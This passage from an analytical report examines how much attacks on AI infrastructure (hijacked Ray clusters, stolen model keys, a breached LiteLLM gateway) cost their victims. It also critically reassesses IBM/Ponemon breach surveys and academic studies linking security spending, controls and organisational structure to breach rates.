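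Microsoft also advises companies to keep provider keys in a managed store instead of the gateway's settings. This helps only partly, because the gateway has to fetch the keys to use them, and an intruder who can run commands inside it may be able to do the same. Blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved services looks more useful. The intruders needed unapproved connections to download their programs, send out the keys and mine, so this restriction would have hampered several stages of the attack. The company would have to update the approved list whenever it adds a provider.

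### The four questions across the cases

| | Ray clusters | Stolen model access | LiteLLM gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner left open | A job interface with no password | Keys in public code, a failed login, weakly protected cloud accounts | A gateway on the internet, probably with known flaws |
| What the attacker spent | Unknown; most tools were free | Unknown; testing a key costs almost nothing | Unknown |
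| What the victim lost | Unknown; one cluster's rent was over $3 million a year (estimated) | About $6,000 to nearly $1 million in charges (measured) | Unknown |
| What the control costs | Unknown; some hours of labour (estimated) | Minutes for a spending limit (estimated); unknown for monitoring | Unknown; about $180 per patch (invented) |

The popular claim depends on the second row, which contains no totals. These reports let us compare the price of a control with the size of a loss, but not the attacker's cost with the defender's.

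Indirect evidence suggests that breaking in took little money or effort. In both the Ray and LiteLLM attacks, intruders brought code to remove other people's miners. They probably wouldn't have written it unless they often found rivals on the same machines, and several groups are unlikely to fight over machines that are hard to break into. On Ray clusters, the intruders who won also changed the firewall to keep the others out, which the owners could have done before the attacks.

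Intruders got in through an old flaw in a web toolkit, keys in public code and a port without a password, all of which were familiar weaknesses long before language models. The access is now worth more, however. A thief with a model key can spend a small company's annual budget overnight, whereas mining cryptocurrency on a stolen server uses up its capacity slowly.

Losses also grew the longer an attack went unnoticed. METR's thief used about $29,000 of credits a day. If METR had cancelled the key after two days instead of three weeks, the total would have been roughly $57,000. Google suspended the idle prototype within a day or so, which limited the loss to $6,000. In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft saw suspicious probing several days before the intruders could run code, so an attentive owner might have stopped them before they took anything. These cases fit Majumdar and Chavan's argument for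 spending on fast repair.

### Which incidents become public

People publish incidents that are large, unusual or instructive. Suppose thieves steal 1,000 keys and run up $500 on each of 990 and $100,000 on each of the other ten. The average loss is $1,495 and the typical loss is $500, but if people publish only the ten biggest losses, the published average is $100,000. The two forum posts about losses of $6,000 and $6,700 help correct this bias, though even those victims had a bill large enough to complain about.

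Failed attacks appear even less often in the record. ITPro reports one from May 2026, in which attackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff, but did not reach the internal data they wanted. Nobody has counted the failed attempts, but if most attempts end like this, the average cost per successful attack is much higher than the successful cases alone suggest.

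As with the scans and decoys, most of the authors also sell protection against the attacks they describe, and several of their reports move directly from the incident to the product. This may affect which incidents they choose and whether they prefer a worst case to a typical one, but it is no reason to doubt the logs. Victims' accounts may also be biased, since a developer who hopes to have a bill cancelled has good reason to blame the provider's design.

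Whether a control is worth buying depends on how often such losses occur as well as their size, so even an accurate bill isn't enough to decide. A $500 control pays for itself if the chance of the loss it prevents is above 0.6% for an $82,314 loss, or above 8.3% for a $6,000 loss. Incident reports give the losses but not the number of companies that made the same mistake and lost nothing.

The incident reports also give little information about the age of the deployments. METR's app is the clearest case of an attack near the start, because it was open for only days, and METR suspects that the intruder found it by searching newly registered websites for words related to AI. The attackers who failed in May also scanned newly deployed services. The idle prototype is a counterexample, because nobody had used it for about five months when the charges appeared. Neither Oligo nor Microsoft says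 when the Ray clusters and the LiteLLM gateway were installed.

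## Surveys of breached firms and security budgets

Many companies that lose money to intruders never publish an account of it, but some will answer questions in confidence. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, has run the best-known survey of such companies since 2005. IBM sponsors the survey, analyses the answers and publishes them. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM also sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour. Every organisation surveyed had suffered a breach, which limits what the answers can show about how likely a breach is.

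### What the $4.99 million covers

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average loss from a breach at a record $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier. It draws on 3,558 interviews that Ponemon conducted at 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026.

These losses are estimates. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, explains that interviewees placed each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact sum, and that Ponemon extrapolated the value of the customers who left. The average breach in that edition cost $4.44 million, made up of $1.47 million for detecting the breach and managing the crisis, $1.38 million in lost business, $1.20 million for helping victims and legal costs, and $0.39 million for notifying people. The total therefore combines breach losses with some detection and repair costs, but excludes what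 the firm had spent on prevention.

Ponemon counts an event as a breach only if it puts confidential records at risk, and it leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records. The study therefore excludes cases where a thief uses a stolen key only to run a model, or a hijacked Ray cluster only to mine cryptocurrency, however large the bill.

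Marlow probably falls outside the study too, because the study includes no breach as small as the theft of a 500-customer list. A stolen customer record cost $192 on average in 2026, but multiplying that by 500 to get a loss of $96,000 would be unreliable, because an investigator's fee doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of records.

Ponemon did not draw a random sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. IBM acknowledges that the sample probably favours firms with mature security programmes. Ponemon also recruits different firms each year, which makes the 12% rise hard to interpret, especially as the average had fallen by 9% the year before. The averages for single regions are even less reliable. IBM (2026) reported an average loss of $7.37 million for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, based on 34 organisations. If one of them had lost $10 million more, that average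 would have been about $294,000 higher.

Security Management's article *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) wrongly gave the overall average loss as $6 million, which is the average only for malicious attacks in which the attacker used AI.

### Incidents that involved the firm's own AI

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) states that more than 20% of the firms reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. ComplexDiscovery, which examined the full study, puts the share at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. That is about 126 of the 602 firms. Of the firms that reported such a breach, 92%, or about 116, lacked "proper AI access controls", according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

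The two most common causes were compromised connected software (programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins) and cloud misconfigurations that affected AI workloads. Each accounted for 27% of the AI incidents, or about 34 firms. Ponemon let firms name more than one type of incident in 2025. If it did so again, the two causes together accounted for 27% to 54% of incidents, depending on how many firms named both. These figures support the earlier impression from incident reports that many intruders reach AI systems through ordinary weaknesses in the software around a model.

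Breaches involving a cloud misconfiguration cost $5.25 million on average, and those involving compromised connected software cost $4.37 million. Each average is based on about 34 firms, so a few expensive cases could account for the difference.

Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents that involved AI and $4.70 million for the rest. These averages combine to $4.99 million only if about 46% of the firms had incidents involving AI, so that group seems to be much wider than the 21% whose models or applications were attacked. It may include the 43% of firms whose incidents involved shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval. The extra $630,000 is therefore not a reliable estimate of what an attack on AI infrastructure costs.

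### What the 92% shows

The 92% covers firms that lacked controls such as multi-factor authentication and role-based access, which gives each user only the rights their job requires, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). It can therefore include firms that hadn't left a server open to strangers. Marlow, for example, might still count as lacking proper controls if it put a single shared password on its gateway. The scan by Hou and colleagues tested only whether a service answered without a login, and outside Ollama only about 5% did. The two results are compatible, because a service can require a login and still give every user too many rights.

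Hindsight may also affect the answers. Someone whose AI system has just let an intruder in is unlikely to describe its controls as proper.

The 92% is informative only when compared with the share of all firms that lack such controls. IBM reports that 40% of the 602 firms in the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. If both questions measure the same thing, firms with AI incidents lacked these controls more often than the sample as a whole, at 92% compared with 60%.

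| Estimated from IBM's percentages | With access controls | Without access controls | All breached firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 241 | 361 | 602 |
| Firms with an AI incident | 10 | 116 | 126 |
| Share with an AI incident | 4% | 32% | 21% |

Using IBM's rounded "one in five" instead of 21% gives shares of 4% and 31%. With either figure, firms without controls were nearly eight times as likely to report an AI incident.

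The 4% figure is based on about ten firms. If five of the 116 had been wrong about their own controls, the shares would be 6% and 31%, and the ratio would fall to five from nearly eight.

A more serious doubt is that the two questions may not measure the same thing. The 40% concerns any use of access controls on AI models and data, while the 92% concerns "proper" controls on models and applications, which sounds like a stricter standard. If only 8% of all the firms met that standard, the ten AI incidents would have happened among 48 firms, a rate of 21%, the same as for everyone else. If 15% met it, the rates would be 11% for those firms and 23% for the rest. The eightfold difference is therefore close to the most that IBM's figures could support, unless the 40% overstates how many firms have proper controls by different amounts in the two groups.

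The 32% figure could also be too low. A firm that runs no AI has nothing to put access controls on and cannot have an attack on its models. If 100 of the 361 firms without controls ran no AI, 44% of the other 261 had an AI incident.

### Why the calculation proves no cause

Access controls may simply be a sign of a well-run security team. Suppose that 200 firms have such a team and 400 do not, and that access controls have no effect. Among the firms with a well-run team, 90% have the controls and 5% suffer an AI incident. Among the others, 15% have the controls and 29% suffer an incident. Across all 600 firms, 11% of those with controls then have an AI incident, compared with 28% of those without.

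Differences in management alone could therefore make the rate more than twice as high among firms without the controls as among firms with them. But they could explain the full difference between 4% and 32% only if nearly every well-run firm had the controls and nearly every other firm lacked them. The controls probably do some good, since several of the thefts described earlier depended on a missing login, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

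If firms described their controls as they were at the time of the interview, a firm that installed controls only after its AI incident would be counted as one whose controls had failed.

The 32% is a share of firms that had already suffered a breach of some kind, so it doesn't measure a firm's risk of an AI incident. Calculating a yearly risk would also require the rates at which firms with and without controls suffer any breach. Ponemon can't supply these because it interviews only firms that had a breach. The next table uses invented breach rates to show how much they affect the yearly risk.

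| Invented yearly chance of any breach | Chance of an AI incident with controls | Chance of an AI incident without controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for both groups | 0.4% | 3.2% | nearly 8 |
| 10% with controls, 20% without | 0.4% | 6.4% | about 15 |
| 40% with controls, 10% without | 1.7% | 3.2% | about 2 |

The last row might describe a world where large banks have the controls and also attract most of the attackers. All three rows fit IBM's figures equally well, but relative to the risk they leave, access controls look four times as valuable in one row as in another (a ratio of eight, against two).

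### Checks before deployment

In 2026, 38% of organisations in the survey required approval before anyone deployed an AI system, down from 45% in 2025, according to Security Management.

Those shares may be far too high. In 2025 Ponemon put this question only to firms that already had a policy on governing AI, which were 37% of the sample, so the 45% amounts to about 17% of all firms. In 2026, 32% of firms had a finished policy. If Ponemon again asked only those firms, then only 12% of all firms required approval.

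Managers can also approve a system without checking its security. Marlow's managers approved the assistant, but its model server was still open. Adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is closer to a security check. Its use rose from 22% to 25%, making it the only one of six comparable practices that became more common. Regular searches for unapproved AI, which can find forgotten pilots, fell from 34% to 29%. Only 19% of organisations reported that the people who set AI policy coordinated with the security team.

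Each of these changes compares two different groups of firms, so the falls don't show that any company dropped a check it used to make. ComplexDiscovery found a similar pattern in AI policies. The share of firms with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. These figures are as consistent with firms catching up as with firms losing interest.

The figures can suggest that many deployments start without a formal check. They can't show whether the unchecked ones had more incidents in their first months, because they don't separate newly installed AI systems from those that had run for years.

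### Thousands against millions

IBM's announcement says that "attacks can be launched for thousands while breaches cost millions", and that this imbalance is changing the economics of cyber risk. Only the "millions" comes from the survey. The word "thousands" links to an Axios article about Anthropic's Mythos model and how quickly it can exploit new flaws.

Comparing the attacker's cost with breach loss leaves out the cost of defence, as in the first Marlow example. IBM's sentence would be true whether the control that would have stopped the attack cost $500 or $500,000. Yet SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) presents the same study as evidence that "the economics of attack and defense have come apart".

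The attacker pays for every attempt, while the victim loses the $4.99 million only when an attempt succeeds. If each attempt costs $5,000 and one in 100 succeeds, each success costs the attacker an average of $500,000. That is still only about a tenth of the victim's loss, but the attacker doesn't collect that loss. Much of it is fees for investigators and lawyers, or business that moves to competitors.

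IT Brew's *AI powers a 12% YOY increase in data breach costs* reports an argument similar to IBM's but better. An IBM researcher thinks automation makes attacks cheap for criminals and expensive for defenders, partly because repairs cost more. IBM's total includes at least part of the cost of detection and repair. Testing the claim would require separating those costs from lost business and comparing them with what attackers paid, but the survey has no data from attackers.

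IBM's evidence that attackers use AI more often may compare two different measures. One in four organisations that suffered a malicious attack said it was AI-driven, which IBM calls a 56% increase from 16% in 2025. But IBM described the 2025 figure as a share of all breaches, only 51% of which were malicious. If both descriptions are exact, the share of malicious attacks driven by AI fell from about 31% to 25%, though IBM may have worded one of them loosely. Victims also often have to guess whether an attacker used AI, and 11% said they couldn't tell. The most common type of AI-driven attack was impersonation with faked voices or video, which has little to do with how well the victim secures its model servers.

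Breach losses can still help a firm set its security budget. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm with a 2% yearly chance of an average breach has an expected loss of about $100,000, so it should spend at most about $37,000 a year on extra protection. But the 2% is made up for this example, and a firm can't estimate its real chance of a breach from a survey of breached firms.

### What firms say they will spend

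Ponemon also asked whether firms would increase security spending after the breach. The share planning to do so was 63% in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 64% in 2026.

In May 2026 Ponemon surveyed the same 602 organisations again about the newest AI models, such as Mythos. 456 replied, and 356 of those had heard about the models' hacking abilities. Of that group, 85% planned to increase security spending. IBM contrasts this with the 64% and concludes that organisations are starting to act on future risk instead of waiting for an incident.

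But all 356 firms had already suffered a breach when they heard the alarming news, so the 85% can't show how a firm behaves before its first breach. As ComplexDiscovery notes, the two percentages also come from different groups. The 85% is about 303 firms, or 50% of the original 602. If the 246 firms that didn't reply or hadn't heard the news were as willing to spend as the original sample, the overall share would be 76%. If none of them planned an increase, it would be 50%, which is lower than before the news. Firms that worry about new threats are probably more likely to have answered a second survey about them.

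A plan to spend more may also mean very little money. If 85% of firms raised their budgets by 1%, the average budget would grow by less than 1%. If 64% raised them by 10%, it would grow by 6.4%. The published answers don't include the size of the increase, the existing budget or whether anyone later spent the money. Nor do they include the share of an IT budget or an AI project that goes to security, which Marlow would need to compare itself with other firms.

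In 2025, 26% of the firms that planned to increase security spending intended to buy tools for governing AI, or about 13% of the whole sample. IBM says that more than half now plan to invest in AI security and governance tools. If that figure also covers only the firms planning an increase, it is about a third of the whole sample.

Firms have used little of their newest technology on the weaknesses that let intruders in. About half of the organisations used AI agents for security, mostly to hunt for intruders and respond to alerts. Only 18% used agents to find and manage vulnerabilities. (Help Net Security gives the 18% as a share of the firms that had agents, which would make it about 9% of all firms.) This emphasis may be reasonable, since in Majumdar and Chavan's model, fast repair is the better strategy when attacks are very cheap. But when the weakness is a missing password, most of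 the effort goes into finding it.

An increase in the security budget after a breach is compatible with the wait-and-see strategy described earlier, but also with a firm having neglected security until it was breached. The survey can't distinguish the two because Ponemon first contacts each firm after its breach.

IBM reports a figure for shortages of security skills but not for the size of security teams. In 2025, 48% of the breached organisations reported a high shortage. Their average loss was $5.22 million, compared with $3.65 million for those with a low shortage or none, a difference of $1.57 million. Suppose, generously, that the shortage caused the whole difference and that one more specialist at $150,000 a year would remove it. At a firm with a 10% yearly chance of a breach, the specialist would save an average of $157,000 a year, slightly more than the specialist costs. With a 2%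 chance, the saving would be only about $31,000. The specialist could be worth much more if they also made a breach less likely, but measuring that effect requires data on firms that were not breached as well as those that were.

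## Statistical studies of security spending and breaches

Researchers have data on organisations with and without breaches, mostly from American hospitals, American universities and companies that buy cyber insurance. Liu and Babar reviewed 203 empirical studies from 12 disciplines in *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches*. In some of the largest datasets, the organisations with the most security have more breaches than the others, which could happen even if the security works well.

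### Why useful spending can look harmful

Suppose heavy security spending halves any firm's chance of a breach. Of 1,000 firms, half are attractive targets, such as banks, and most of these spend heavily. The other half interest attackers much less, and most spend little.

| Invented figures | Breaches among heavy spenders | Breaches among light spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets | 40 of 400 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
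| Other firms | 2 of 100 (2%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| All firms | 42 of 500 (8.4%) | 36 of 500 (7.2%) |
| Breaches that the firms notice | 38 of 500 (7.6%) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |

Within each group, heavy spenders are half as likely as light spenders to have a breach. Overall, they have slightly more breaches because most of them are attractive targets. The last row shows the breaches that would be recorded if heavy spenders noticed 90% of theirs and light spenders noticed only half. Someone with only those records would conclude that security spending doubles the risk of a breach.

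Breaches also increase security spending. Murphy and Stone (2025) write in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that firms which have neglected security tend to spend dramatically more on it after a successful attack. A firm that is breached in March and doubles its security budget in June appears in that year's data as a big spender with a breach. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each year's breaches with the previous year's spending, but that doesn't solve the problem in the table, because a bank is an attractive target every year.

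*Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 US-listed firms for eight years and found that IT investment and breaches influenced each other. It concluded that security measures may not prevent breaches unless the firm also gives security more attention.

### Buying before or after a breach

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) classified security investments that hospitals made before a breach as proactive and those they made in response to one as reactive. The paper used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how the rate of breaches over time varies with a hospital's characteristics.

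In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson reports on a five-year study of 2,386 US hospitals, in which proactive security investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones. Proactive investment was also more cost-effective when Kwon and Johnson included the costs of security programmes and of disclosing breaches.

This is evidence against the wait-and-see strategy, at least for hospitals, but a hospital that buys security after a breach may have been easier to break into from the start. Suppose that 200 careless hospitals each have a 10% chance of a breach every year, 800 careful ones each have a 2% chance, and security tools have no effect. In the first year, 20 careless hospitals and 16 careful ones have a breach, and all 36 buy tools. The next year, 6.4% of these buyers have a breach, compared with 3.5% of the other hospitals, so buying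 after a breach looks bad only because a larger share of the buyers are careless.

Kwon and Johnson's design reduces this problem a little, because some of the hospitals they counted as reactive investors had not been breached themselves. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* that Kwon and Johnson also counted a hospital's investment as reactive if the breach had happened at another hospital in the same health system.

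### Security tools that hospitals adopt only in form

Angst, Block and colleagues studied a larger group, about 80% of US hospitals, from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many of up to ten security tools each hospital used, such as firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and fingerprint scanners. They expected hospitals with more tools to have fewer breaches but found the reverse. Their coefficients imply that each additional tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005.

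They propose that some hospitals adopt technology "symbolically", to satisfy regulators and peers, while others build it into their daily work. They compare symbolic adoption to putting an alarm sticker on a house that has no alarm. This is plausible and would explain why buying more tools doesn't always help.

However, Angst and colleagues inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters without observing how any hospital used its tools. Their statistical model sorted hospitals by breach history into one group whose chance of a breach rose steeply and another whose chance stayed fairly flat. Hospitals in the steep group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller health systems. The researchers labelled this group symbolic adopters because institutional theory, which studies how organisations seek approval from those around them, had led them to expect symbolic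 adopters to have these traits. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but those mostly fell into the other group.

The model used breaches to identify the "symbolic" hospitals, so it is unsurprising that this group had more breaches. The group can include at most about one hospital in 20. In the model, its chance of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 121 of 5,882 hospitals (2%) had a breach that year.

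The coefficients do not clearly show that tools worked better for the "substantive" group either. In 2013, each additional tool was associated with roughly 70% higher odds of a breach in that group and 40% higher odds in the symbolic one. The association grew faster among symbolic adopters, which is the result Angst and colleagues emphasise, but it started lower and was still weaker after nine years.

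Reverse causation could explain part of this, because the main measure averages a hospital's tools over all the years. A tool that a hospital bought in 2010 because of a breach in 2006 raises the hospital's average for the whole period. Angst and colleagues checked for this by comparing tools with later breaches, and breaches with later tools. The results hardly changed, which makes it less likely that breaches alone drove the purchases. But a similar pattern in both directions would also appear if large, prominent hospitals simply had more tools and more breaches.

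The count of breaches is uncertain too. When a health system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the system, partly because more than 77% of hospitals used a shared index of patients. This gave 515 hospitals with a breach for 2005 to 2010. Kwon and Johnson, who used the same databases without this rule, had found 234.

### Who makes the decisions

A developer who didn't need anyone's approval set up Marlow's open server. Research on universities suggests that putting one office in charge may help. *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017) studied 505 American institutions over four years. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and the difference was greatest where the computing environment was most complex.

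The later version of the study, with 504 institutions, had the same result. Maryland Smith's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020) gives the researchers' explanation that a single department can rarely afford a security specialist, but a central office can. When that office learns of a weakness, it can warn every department and deploy a fix. Public universities and those that do a lot of research benefited most.

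A study of 456 US corporations found that those with a wider variety of applications had more breaches, and those that concentrated their IT staff had fewer.

This doesn't prove that centralising prevents breaches, since a university that is easy to run from one office may also be easy to protect. Differences in detection are unlikely to explain the link, because a central office probably notices more breaches than scattered departments do, which would make centralisation look worse than it is.

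Small firms such as Marlow may not be able to hire a specialist even centrally. Liu and colleagues also found that universities that outsourced their security were less likely to have a breach, after correcting for the fact that each university chooses whether to outsource. The correction relies on a statistical model of that choice, so this result is less certain than a trial's would be.

### Controls and insurance claims

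Insurers know which customers file claims, and they ask customers about their security. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance and consulting group Marsh McLennan, combines both kinds of data for claims between November 2020 and November 2021. For each security control, it divides the claim rate of firms without the control by the claim rate of firms with it. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to report an incident, including incidents that caused no insured loss.

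| Control | Firms that have it | Claim rate without it, divided by rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces approved settings | 96% | 5.58 |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| High-severity flaws patched within seven days (target) | 24% | 2.19 |
| Critical flaws patched within seven days (target) | 53% | 1.57 |
| Multi-factor authentication for all remote logins | No figure | 1.25 |
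| Multi-factor authentication for all administrator accounts | No figure | 0.85 |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote logins, administrators and sensitive systems | No figure | 1.44 |

The top control is the most relevant to AI infrastructure because it deals with weak defaults and misconfigurations. Software that applies this control would have reversed the change that opened Marlow's model server, if someone had enrolled the rented machine.

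The 5.58 may rest on very few claims, however, because only 4% of firms lacked the control. In a sample of 1,000 firms, 40 would lack it. If 2% of the other 960 filed a claim, a ratio of 5.58 would mean four or five claims among the 40, and one claim more or less would change the ratio by more than 1. Firms that lack such a common control may also have many other weaknesses, and Marsh McLennan considered each control on its own.

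The two patching figures suggest that this happens. Fast patching of critical flaws has the lower ratio, although it should matter more because critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones. A likely reason is that over half of firms promise to patch critical flaws within a week, while only a quarter promise this for high-severity flaws. Firms that make the second promise are probably unusually disciplined, and their other habits also keep claims down.

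Firms with multi-factor authentication for administrators appear about 18% more likely to make a claim, which Marsh McLennan treats as no effect. A second proof of identity seems unlikely to cause a breach, so the figure may be due to chance, or the firms that bought this protection may have been at greater risk.

The 2025 update compared claims with answers from thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). It reports smaller differences, though for narrower comparisons. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) states that firms that rehearsed their breach response were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection, which watches for suspicious activity, was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. Phishing-resistant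 multi-factor authentication was associated with a 9% lower chance than the ordinary kind.

A rehearsal trains staff to respond to a break-in, so it can't directly prevent one. Marsh attributes the 13% difference to better security habits and stronger controls at firms that rehearse. If rehearsals caused the whole difference, a firm with a 2% yearly chance of the average breach in IBM's survey would save about $13,000 a year on average. That would justify a $5,000 exercise but not a $20,000 one.

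Insured firms are also an unusual group. Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance. They also cite a survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending to apply for cover. Adoption of multi-factor authentication is close to 90% or 100% in Marsh's data, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, compared with 40% of businesses in the UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite. Applicants may also exaggerate their security, since their answers can affect whether they get cover. If some firms claim a control they don't have, its measured benefit will usually be too small.

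### Breaches in periods of change

None of these results shows whether systems are most at risk when they are new, though Angst and colleagues come close to claiming that they are. They write that security tools take at least a year to bring benefits, and that until then, having more tools seems to be associated with more breaches. They suggest this is because staff struggle with an unfamiliar system and make mistakes.

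But the study measures time from 2005, when its data begin, and many hospitals had installed their tools before then. The pattern depends on a jump from 9 breaches in 2005 to 202 in 2006, followed by a fall to 37 in 2007. A few large health systems could have caused most of the jump, because one breach at a system counted against all its hospitals. Most of the breaches came from a public list whose coverage began in 2005, and the list may have missed many while it was new.

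Electronic health records are a better parallel to AI, because US law rewarded hospitals for adopting them and many did so within a few years. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied how breaches changed after hospitals attested to "meaningful use" of these records. They found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. That result doesn't cover outsiders who find an open server. Hospitals also attest after they have started using the system, so the riskiest weeks might have passed by then.

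Studies disagree on whether organisations that adopt new technology early face a higher risk of breaches. *Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk*, which examined breaches between 2013 and 2021, found that more innovative firms had a higher risk, though less so if their managers had IT expertise. Angst and colleagues found nearly the opposite among hospitals. Their index gives more weight to rare technology, so a system found in 10% of hospitals adds 0.9 to a hospital's score and one found in 90% adds 0.1. A hospital scoring eight points higher than another, about one standard deviation, had roughly 43% lower odds of belonging to the group with rising breaches.

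The two findings can both be true if early adopters take on more risk but are often better at managing it. In *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments*, Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2021) found that security spending was associated with fewer breaches in hospitals that had digitalised little, but with more breaches in those that had digitalised a lot. Highly digitalised hospitals may attract more attackers or detect more breaches, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that their spending caused more breaches. The result is mildly encouraging for a firm like Marlow, which has few digital systems.

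Moving to the cloud seems to improve security on average. Researchers who studied US federal agencies found fewer breaches at those that moved old systems to the cloud. They also found fewer at agencies that invested more in new systems than at those that invested more in maintaining old ones. Choi cites a 2025 study by Tanriverdi and colleagues in which firm-wide data analytics platforms reduced complexity and improved security.

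These averages could still hide a higher risk just after deployment. Suppose an old system has a 0.2% chance of a breach every month, and its replacement has a 1% chance in the first month and 0.05% in each later month. Over a year, the new system's risk is about 1.6%, compared with 2.4% for the old one. The replacement would look safer in yearly data, even though its first-month risk was five times the old system's monthly risk.

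None of these studies compares the same firms before and after they merged or installed AI. A proper test would need the date each firm installed a system, and would compare the months before and after with the same months at firms that installed nothing. Mergers would also suit this method, because the companies know when they started to connect their networks.

A study of whether breach risk rises when firms first deploy AI would have to be large. If firms normally have a 2% yearly chance of a breach, 1,000 of them would have about five breaches in three months. If the risk doubled during the first three months of a deployment, they would have about ten, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. With 10,000 firms, the expected numbers would be 50 and 100, and that difference would be convincing.

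The hospital results apply only partly to AI. The breaches studied were exposures of sensitive data, some of them accidental, so a stolen model key that leads to a huge bill might not count. The security tools also differ; a fingerprint scanner on a ward, for example, does not protect an open Ollama server. The finding about central decisions probably applies best, because it depends on whether someone knows about a system and can fix it, whatever software the system runs.

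### Amount, timing and kind

A company can't work out a security budget from these studies, because most of them count tools or yes-or-no answers. They also don't test the Gordon–Loeb ceiling, which would require estimating how much risk each additional dollar removes. At most, they give reason to doubt that buying more products will by itself reduce breaches.

Kwon and Johnson's result supports spending on security before a breach rather than after one. It should apply best to systems that resemble a hospital's, such as a vector database full of customer documents, whose owner may have to disclose a leak. It gives weaker support for early spending on a model server that holds no company data.

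The evidence is more consistent about the kind of spending. Firms using multi-factor authentication had clearly fewer claims only when they used it for all three kinds of access. Endpoint detection did better the more computers it covered, and universities did better when one office made the decisions. These are all correlations, but they come from different organisations and methods. For Marlow, they suggest putting the contractor in charge of every AI component, including the rented machine, and applying the office's existing login and settings rules to all of them before buying another security product.
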